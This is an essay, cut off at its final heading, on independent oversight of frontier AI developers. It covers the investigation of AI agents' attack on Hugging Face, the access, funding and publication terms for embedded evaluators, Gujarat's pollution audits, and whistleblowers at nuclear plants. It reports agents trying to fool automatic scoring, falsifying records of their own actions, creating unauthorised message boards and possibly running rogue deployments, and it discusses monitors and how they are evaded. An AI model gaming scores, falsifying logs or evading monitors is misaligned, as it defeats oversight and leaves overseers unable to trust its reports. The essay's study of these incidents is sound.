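The investigation also corrected OpenAI's public explanation of the attack, which was that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks have this flaw. Removing those tasks might have removed the agents' reason to attack, whereas hiding the solutions more carefully would not have.

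In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents falsified records of their actions. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scoring system rather than people. But a large and skilful falsification would be harder to notice, so the researchers could not rule one out.

The researchers could have established almost none of this by testing released models. They needed the transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and a developer could have withheld all of them.

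#### What it could not establish

The researchers could not query the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that no outsider could put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again, or something worse.

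They also could not explain how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be why the agents followed requests from strangers on a message board. This is plausible, and the training data might have confirmed or refuted it, but the subject was out of scope.

One commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for these limits. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents if companies did not grant it. The comparison is useful because a crash investigator who could study only the last two and a half weeks of an aircraft's history would often miss an earlier faulty repair that caused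 the crash.

### Documents and staff

The three investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, which helped them understand how OpenAI had put the data together. Several of the researchers also said that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which the July transcripts could not have shown.

Questioning staff and reading internal documents are also the best ways to learn how people responded to a danger. An evaluator could read every transcript from May and June without learning why OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents from using message boards. To find out, she would need the alerts, the messages between the people on call and a chance to question them. The Australian government's correspondence about the Medicare breach shows how officials handled OpenAI's warning, but outsiders have no similar record from OpenAI showing why the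 company took so long to send it.

Documents can mislead because people write many of them knowing that a superior or a court may read them. Conversations can also mislead, particularly if the company decides whom the evaluator meets. An evaluator with access to both can ask staff about what she has read and check what they say against the records.

### What METR and Apollo ask for

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own list of what investigators need. The table's left column follows The Decoder's account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

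| What METR said investigators need | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
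| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For an even more thorough investigation, METR would like developers to remove parts of the training data and test the effect. It accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, as the inquiry at OpenAI did within about six weeks of the attack. No outsider is known to have begun an investigation of the more thorough kind.

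In October METR argued that, as AI systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record and display what their agents do as critical to security. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that a log is weak evidence, for the company's own staff as well as for an evaluator, if the agent it describes can alter it. METR had already spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, with the company's permission, and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator who relies on records from such systems should probably be able to test them this way.

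Apollo Research wants access equivalent to an employee's. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a minimal starting point, that the developer make specific claims about safety and the evaluators try to prove or disprove them. This approach usefully ties access to a purpose, since a developer that makes a claim can hardly call the evidence for it irrelevant. The paper warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

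Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims that Apollo is examining at OpenAI. Each claim needs different evidence. To check that training did not reward subversion, an evaluator needs the training tasks and scores. To check that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, she needs the models. To check that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, she needs the monitors and a chance to try to evade them.

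The remaining claim, that models never attempted subversion during internal use, is the hardest to confirm because of the word "never". If a share p of all runs contains an attempt and the evaluator reads n runs at random, the chance that she sees no attempts is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After reading 3,000 clean transcripts, she could be fairly confident that fewer than one run in a thousand contained an attempt, but ten million runs could still include almost 10,000 attempts. She could do better by searching the complete records, but she would find only what her software recognised.

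METR and Apollo both do this kind of work, so they benefit from wide access. But OpenAI's investigation supports their main point, because the conclusions improved each time the company provided more access, and the largest remaining gaps were in the areas it had closed off.

### Why developers give less

Companies worry that an embedded evaluator will take what she learns to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on people familiar with the negotiations, describes two precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed by October. Employees might watch the evaluators at work, and someone embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make evaluators harder to find in a field with so few experts, and would prevent them from comparing companies directly.

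A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial secrets. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main research model, citing intellectual property. Those details might have been valuable to a competitor, but they might also have helped explain the attack.

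Security is a separate concern, because even a well-intentioned evaluator can have data stolen. METR disclosed in August that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably worry about similar incidents if METR were storing an unreleased model's weights.

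The risk varies a great deal with the kind of access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have worked out characteristics of a model and extracted training data just by querying it. Customers can already query a public model, so an evaluator who does the same adds little risk. Access to weights adds much more, and transcripts and emails can contain customers' private information.

Evaluators can avoid many of these risks by working on the company's own computers, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations, meant to protect both the evaluator and the developer's data. The investigators at OpenAI used a simpler method. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and asked for each set of data, and in one case they examined nearly 19 million further records together with an OpenAI employee. This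 kept the company in control of its systems, but the investigators had to know what to ask for, whereas an employee with ordinary access can come across something by accident.

Such safeguards make it harder to justify refusing access altogether, but they do not settle how much access is enough. OpenAI may withhold some kinds of information from Apollo, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would struggle to check this promise, because it would need to know about information it had not received.

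OpenAI and Apollo Research were already arguing in public by early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of not granting the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had taken the scope of the whole assessment to be part of a single model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

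Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit is. But a single training run, however large, cannot show what models did while OpenAI's employees were using them, which is the subject of one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to check. Nightingale, the nonprofit that helped uncover the German case, thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

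## Who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and who decides what is published

An evaluator who sees everything she asks for can still report too little. The company usually chooses her, may pay her or supply her computing power, can decline to renew her agreement, and reads her report before the public does. Even an honest evaluator may settle doubtful points in the company's favour because she would like to be invited back.

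Outsiders would struggle to notice if a report left something out, because it can look just like a report on a company with nothing to hide. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India, where economists could compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and waste water. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000.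 Many auditors evidently skipped some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

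- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

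Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, whose auditors had not expected this. The auditors had reported 93% of soot and dust readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

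The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They too reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories under the old system, so better incentives seem to have made the same firms more honest.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut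 off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was small.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a factory could still pay an assigned auditor for a good report, and without random assignment, auditors would still get work by being known as lenient. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors. But the results convinced the state, and since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random throughout Gujarat and factories have paid a fixed price.

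### What carries over to six AI companies

Payment from a central pool would be easy to copy. If a thorough audit of each company costs $5 million a year, the six companies that signed the White House Accord would need to contribute a total of $30 million a year, which is little for companies of their size.

Repeat checks might work even better for AI evaluations than they did for pollution audits in Gujarat. The smoke an auditor measured is gone by the time the engineers arrive, but a transcript stays the same, so a second team can read what the first team read. The second team could check whether an agent left its test environment, but not a judgement such as "the risk is low", because nobody has a true value to compare it with. A bonus for agreeing with the second team on such judgements would reward evaluators for thinking alike.

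Random assignment is harder to copy. In the second year of the experiment, 34 audit firms worked in the two regions, and any of them could measure soot. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they specialise, so a simple lottery might send SecureBio's biologists to inspect a monitoring system. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where this takes a lot of effort. It seems more practical to hold a lottery among the few teams qualified for a particular job, with terms of two or three years. If companies also insisted that no evaluator work at two of them at once, six developers would need six separate teams.

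The small number of AI companies also affects evaluators' incentives. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to behave better in concentrated markets, because each has more of a reputation to protect, although they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight. But a team of auditors in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year, so it could risk offending one. METR, by contrast, studied four companies in early 2026, and would have lost a quarter of them if one had stopped cooperating.

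Honest reports also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but an evaluator who publishes a damning report on an AI company today mostly has to hope that customers, journalists or the company's board will act.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to examine several developers at once. With help from a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR agreed the terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought. The companies could decide whether non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR did not give them editorial control over the report.

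A company could also leave the pilot without any public announcement. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, since none of them risked bad publicity by withdrawing. But it also made leaving easy for a company that disliked what METR was finding. Under such a rule, the published list of participants includes only companies that were content to stay, and readers could easily mistake them for a fair sample of the industry.

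METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its judgements. Few auditors would put this in writing, and the disclosure helps readers, but they cannot correct for the influence without knowing which judgements it affected and in which direction.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing. All four companies stayed in the study despite this finding, so the terms allowed METR to publish bad news about the industry. The terms might not work as well for bad news about a single company, because executives can more easily accept a worrying finding that also applies to their competitors.

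### Free computing and the next invitation

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its work on risk assessment. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR writes on its website that it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its policy used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it would accept money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

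METR accepts access to models and a large amount of free computing from the companies it studies. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing. A donor could pay for the computing instead, but METR would still need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. By September 2026, METR had listed 22 assessments and marked 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. It carried out the other three without the developer's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

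This dependence can affect an evaluator's work before she starts writing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, and that this shapes the questions they ask. An evaluator may similarly decide not to propose a study that she expects the company to refuse, and readers would see no redaction to show that it was left out.

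An evaluator's own rules can also limit what the public hears. In February 2026 METR published parts of its confidentiality policy, under which staff must not comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping comparisons of companies. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such a policy. But it means the public can learn what METR's staff saw almost only from the official report, so the terms of its publication matter a lot.

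### The negotiations that Reuters described

On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

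Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

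The anonymous sources may have had a stake in the outcome, since publicity would help the evaluators in a negotiation. But Reuters had also seen a contract between an AI company and an evaluation firm that could bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two days after the article, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over what METR publishes but required SecureBio to get approval before publishing, which fits what Anthropic had told Reuters. It is unclear whether the talks would have ended the same way without public attention.

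The evaluators had also tried to strengthen their position in September, when they published a letter setting minimum conditions, including independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Shared conditions make it harder for a company to choose whichever evaluator demands least, but only if the evaluators stick to them.

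Reuters also described how OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, and how METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

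Changes of tone and emphasis deserve more attention than they get. If an evaluator moves a finding from the first page to an appendix, most reporters will not see it, and a notice about redactions would not cover the change because nothing was deleted. But companies also catch real mistakes when they review drafts, and correcting these makes a report fairer. Publishing a company's comments on the draft with the final report would let readers judge whether it had corrected errors or softened the message.

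### Ways to choose and pay an evaluator

The table compares the main options. A country could combine any method of selection with any source of money.

| Design | Nearest example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses | METR at Anthropic; the Illinois audit law | It is quick, and the company may share more with people it trusts | A lenient evaluator gets more work |
| A regulator chooses | Experts appointed by the European Commission under the AI Act | The company cannot shop around | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
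| A lottery | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Nobody can steer the choice | It needs several qualified candidates |
| The company pays a fee | Most financial audits | The company bears the cost of its own audit | The evaluator may lose income if she displeases her client |
| A levy pays into a common pool | The central pool in the Gujarat experiment, though the researchers raised the money themselves | Income does not depend on the findings | It needs a law, and somebody has to set the right fee |
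| Donors pay | METR | No money comes from the company | Donations may not be enough, and donors have views of their own |

American legislators have mostly let companies choose their own evaluators, even where they require or propose audits. Licences and registers can keep out incompetent evaluators, but they do not stop a company from picking the most lenient one on the list. Suppose five evaluators qualify and one is known to be lenient. A company that can choose freely can hire that evaluator every year. Under a lottery, it would get that evaluator one year in five on average, and the evaluator would no longer gain work by being lenient.

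When a company chooses its evaluators and negotiates with each one separately, it learns which of them accepts the least access and can take this into account when it offers the next contract. OpenAI negotiated separately with four organisations for its programme, and in many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer.

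Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Even so, governments have rarely changed who hires the auditor. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the SEC testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

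Donations avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but they introduce a milder one. METR describes its mission partly in terms of the danger that humanity could lose control of AI, and people who share this worry are presumably more likely to donate to it. A sceptic could suspect METR of overestimating the danger, while others suspect it of being too polite to the companies. These pressures may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. A levy would be better in the long run, if only because it would let evaluators with different views compete for the work.

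A more modest reform would let companies keep choosing their evaluators but fix the fee and the length of the agreement in advance. New York's attorney general took a similar approach in 2008, when he got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings. An AI company could sign for two years and give up the right to end the agreement early, except for a serious breach that it would have to explain in public. The evaluator would still want the next contract, but she could not lose the current one over a critical finding. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt this without waiting for Congress.

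### One finding under four publication rules

Suppose an evaluator is examining a developer's new training method, which competitors don't know about. In a test, she has the developer's old model and one trained with the new method each attempt 100 forbidden actions. The developer's monitor misses 10 of the old model's attempts and 40 of the new model's. Further experiments convince her that the new method is the cause, but she cannot prove this to readers without describing the method.

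Companies and legislators have four main ways of dealing with such a finding. The company may be able to veto the whole report. It may be able to remove only the kinds of information listed in the agreement. It may have wider powers to redact, but the evaluator can disclose that the company used them. Or the evaluator may send a confidential full report to a regulator and publish a shorter one.

| Rule | What happens to the report | What readers learn |
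|---|---|---|
| Veto | The company blocks it, or allows it only without the finding | Nothing about the problem |
| Listed redactions | The list includes training methods but not test results, so the evaluator removes only the description of the method | The monitor missed 40 attempts instead of 10 after an unspecified change in training |
| Disclosed redactions | The company removes the description and the numbers, and the evaluator says that important evidence is missing | Monitoring became less reliable, but they cannot check how much or why |
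| Confidential full report | A regulator receives the method, the numbers and the reasoning | As much as the public version contains, while the regulator can check the rest |

The company's veto over publication is the worst of these because the company has a good reason to use it. Its monitoring method is a trade secret, so nobody outside can tell whether the company is protecting the secret or hiding a weak monitor. The veto can also suppress a finding without being used, because an evaluator who expects a refusal may leave the finding out of her draft.

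The two sides write a list before they know the results, so the company cannot tailor it to an embarrassing finding. But the wording has to be narrow. "Model architecture" would leave the test results in the report, whereas "information about training" might cover the entire finding. The company could also argue that a competitor could learn from the numbers themselves. If they show that monitoring suddenly got worse, the competitor may guess what kind of method would do that.

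Disclosed redactions are more flexible. For example, readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic knew they were missing most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, and could trust the conclusions a little less. A notice is useful only if it explains how much the missing material matters. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators could disclose "major" redactions, which raises the question of who decides what is major. Readers will also stop paying attention to notices if nearly every report carries the same one.

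Of these arrangements, only a confidential report to a regulator lets someone outside the company check the evidence in full. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier's reports would go to the Commerce Department. Such a report helps only if the regulator has staff who understand the finding and the power to order a repair. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of the bank's faults but did not get them fixed in time. A government file of AI companies' secrets would also attract thieves, so officials might do better to read the description of the method on the company's premises.

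*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what the public version can include when publication could cause harm. The company could still correct errors and point out security risks, but the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement would stay on the record. The article proposes this for dangerous technical details, but the same reviewer could also judge claims about trade secrets. The reviewer's job would be much smaller than the evaluator's, which matters because the field has so few experts.

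The best way to handle the finding about the monitor is probably to publish it with disclosed redactions and give a regulator the full report. The public would learn that monitoring had become less reliable, the regulator would learn why, and competitors would not learn the method. Both reports would need a deadline, because a company that cannot remove a finding might still delay it until the model it concerns has been replaced.

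## Whether evaluators can replace whistleblowers

Evaluators and employees are good at different things, and each does much better with the other's help. An evaluator who has wide access and can publish what she finds might still reduce the need for employees to risk their careers by reporting danger. She can read the logs herself, and the company cannot fire her, though it may be able to end her agreement.

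Evaluators have far more material than they can read. Jacob Krell, who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that auditors of large computer systems make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, but "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance." An employee may read even less, but she knows which week the alerts went off and which colleague was worried. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from OpenAI's researchers about earlier message boards that they could not have found in their transcripts.

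Employees have the opposite problem, because they may know where to look but be unable to prove anything. OpenAI's (2024) policy on raising concerns asked staff not to conduct their own investigations, since this might compromise the company's. The rule is sensible, because an amateur investigator can easily destroy evidence or alert the wrong person, but it leaves a worried employee with only a suspicion. An evaluator can ask for the records that would confirm it, and can keep asking even if the employee loses their job.

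### The chance of catching an incident

Suppose an incident leaves traces in 20 of a developer's records, and an evaluator reads 1% of all the records at random. She misses any one trace with probability 0.99, so the chance that she sees at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose also that fifty employees have seen the evidence and that each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, which gives a 64% chance of at least one report. If the evaluator's luck has nothing to do with the employees' courage, the incident stays hidden only when both fail. The chance that somebody detects it is:

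1 − 0.82 × 0.36 ≈ 70%

The evaluator adds only about six percentage points, but this understates the value of giving an outsider so much access. The calculation counts every employee report as a success, and many reports fail because the employee has no proof. If only findings backed by the company's records count, employees contribute nothing by themselves and the chance of success is back to 18%.

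An employee can change this by telling the evaluator where to look. Suppose her tip narrows the search to a tenth of the records. With the same amount of reading, the evaluator can now cover 10% of that part, and her chance of seeing a trace rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If she gets such a tip 64% of the time and otherwise reads at random, the chance of a documented finding is:

0.64 × 0.88 + 0.36 × 0.18 ≈ 63%

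This is more than three times the original 18%, although the evaluator has not read any extra pages. The tip can also be vague. An employee too frightened to describe an incident might still suggest that the evaluator look at last month's training runs.

A real evaluator would search the records with software as well as reading a sample, so on her own she could do much better than 18%. But she would still have to think of the right search. Anthropic found its three intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it the idea to look. A good tip from an employee could likewise give an evaluator the idea for a search.

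#### When a company restricts both

When the same executives control the evaluator's access to records and the treatment of employees, they can lower both chances at once. Suppose the company delivers records so slowly that the evaluator reads only 0.2% of them, and a visible dismissal cuts each employee's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.5%. The evaluator's chance of seeing a trace falls to about 4%, the chance of an employee report falls to about 22%, and the chance of at least one of the two falls from 70% to 25%. The evaluator will probably get fewer tips too.

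Critics accuse OpenAI of doing something like this. On 9 September, the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour. That autumn, OpenAI went on to dismiss three safety researchers and limit Apollo's contacts with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sees the dismissals as a further reason for staff to keep quiet with outsiders. One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, evaluators were still negotiating small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

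OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns, and the restrictions may well have had separate, legitimate causes. But an engineer with a worry still has to deal with the combined effect.

### How nuclear regulators use both

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had both inspectors and whistleblowers as sources of information for decades. It keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, traditionally at least two at each operating site. The country has 95 operating commercial reactors, and the basic inspection programme involves thousands of hours for each, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. With this much inspection, the nuclear industry is probably where inspectors would have the best chance of replacing whistleblowers.

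The NRC nevertheless runs a separate programme for safety allegations, many of them from workers. Its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations that year and 268 the year before. Some are about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories, so reactors average fewer than three each a year. The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations in 2024, down from 26% in 2023. Over five years it substantiated about 22% of the individual concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users.

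At a substantiation rate of around 20%, tips would be excellent leads for an AI evaluator, because only about one in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed contained an intrusion. Even if only one tip in a hundred from an AI company's staff proved right, following up a tip would be more than 200 times as likely to uncover an intrusion as reading a random run.

#### What each channel missed

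In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, noticed that staff at one reactor routinely moved all its hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the licence allowed. They had done this for years, and on-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let it pass. Galatis complained inside the company and then went to the NRC, and *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996. By that spring all three of the site's reactors were out of service, and the oldest never restarted.

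The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows the value of a regulator. After engineers found cracks in the nozzles on top of other reactors, the NRC pressed Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection, which it did in February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to contain the reactor's high-pressure water. Staff had photographed rust on the reactor two years earlier, but neither they nor the resident inspectors had got the problem fixed.

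The NRC knew to worry about Davis-Besse because it oversees every plant, while a worker at one plant may never hear about cracks at another. An evaluator who works with several AI companies has a similar advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed a rule against evaluators working at two companies at once, which would remove some of that advantage.

#### What a burst of allegations can reveal

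Workers can also tell a regulator that their colleagues are afraid to speak up, which an inspector would struggle to learn from maintenance logs. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment". According to its statistics by site, it received five allegations about the St Lucie plant in Florida in 2022, four in 2023 and 21 in 2024. Several of the 2024 allegations described a chilled environment in the operations department, and the NRC substantiated them.

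The number fell to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Managers may have improved the atmosphere, or workers may have given up on reporting. The count alone doesn't show which, so somebody has to ask. Similarly, an AI evaluator who gets no tips from a company's staff should be careful about taking this as good news.

The NRC links its two channels. When inspectors suspect a deliberate violation, they enter it in the same system as workers' allegations. Staff also look at recent allegations during their regular assessments of each reactor, and a sudden increase can lead to a closer review.

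The NRC has been less successful at dealing with retaliation. Complaints of "discrimination", its term for punishing workers who raise safety concerns, were the largest category in 2024. Only 41% of those about reactors contained enough facts to support a reasonable suspicion. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints, though most of those that deserved an investigation were still open. An investigation that lasts a year may be hard on a worker who has lost her income, even if she wins.

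The comparison with AI has limits. The NRC enforces detailed rules, so workers and inspectors can often agree on what counts as a violation, and it can order a reactor to shut down. METR has no such rules or power at Anthropic. If anything, this makes employees more important to an AI evaluator, because she has no rulebook to use when deciding what to check.

### The companies' case for controlled contact

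An AI company has good reasons to limit what employees can tell evaluators. An engineer may not know which details a competitor would find valuable, and nobody can redact a conversation afterwards. In its current policy on raising concerns, OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret, and cites the importance of its technology to national security. It adds that staff keep the right to make legally protected disclosures.

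Employees can also be wrong, or angry about something else. A company that arranges the meetings can send evaluators the person who knows how the monitoring works. ITPro quotes OpenAI promising discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. If evaluators and the company's own investigators question the same witnesses about an incident, the witnesses may start to repeat what they have heard. A company that California is suing also has to consider that the state could demand an evaluator's notes.

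These arguments are better reasons to limit what employees may discuss than to limit who may talk. An engineer can report that someone switched off the monitoring without explaining how the model works. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to the first kind of limit, because they restrict subjects rather than people. According to Hindustan Times, the company says the excluded subjects have a high risk of leaking.

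The table compares the rules at the two companies with those at nuclear plants.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | NRC inspectors at a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may talk to them | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | The company encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Any worker may speak privately to an inspector about a suspected violation |
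| What they can do with a tip | Publish it only with independent proof or OpenAI's attestation | Publish findings, subject to narrow redactions | Open an investigation that can lead to penalties |
| Legal protection for the employee | No American law specifically protects reports to evaluators | The same | Federal law forbids retaliation for reports to the NRC |

Anthropic's exclusions still leave a gap, because a model's architecture can itself be dangerous. If an Anthropic employee shared the dismissed OpenAI researchers' worry about designs that hide a model's reasoning, she could not explain it fully to METR. To report concerns like this, she would need a regulator or another recipient permitted to hear the secret.

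### Four rules that would join the channels

#### Private interviews

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff work on the company's equipment and there must be a record of formal conversations, Infobae reports. A record protects both sides from being misquoted. But an employee may reasonably fear that her managers will read it, so the evaluator should keep the record and decide which parts to use, and the company should see only those parts.

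An employee's privacy also depends on who else the evaluator interviews. If the evaluator meets one member of a team of five and then asks for an unusual log, the team's manager can guess the source. The evaluator could instead routinely interview all five and request a month of logs even when she needs only one night's. This takes more time, but employees are much safer if meeting the evaluator is routine.

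#### A right to approach the evaluator

The people with the most useful information may not be on any list of contacts, since a company that has overlooked a problem will also overlook the employee who noticed it. An evaluator can ask to meet someone who is not on the list only if she already knows about that person. Giving every employee the right to approach evaluators would solve this.

Employees would also have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An engineer with a serious complaint about Anthropic might prefer to take it to METR, which accepts no payment from the company for its risk assessment work.

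#### Legal protection

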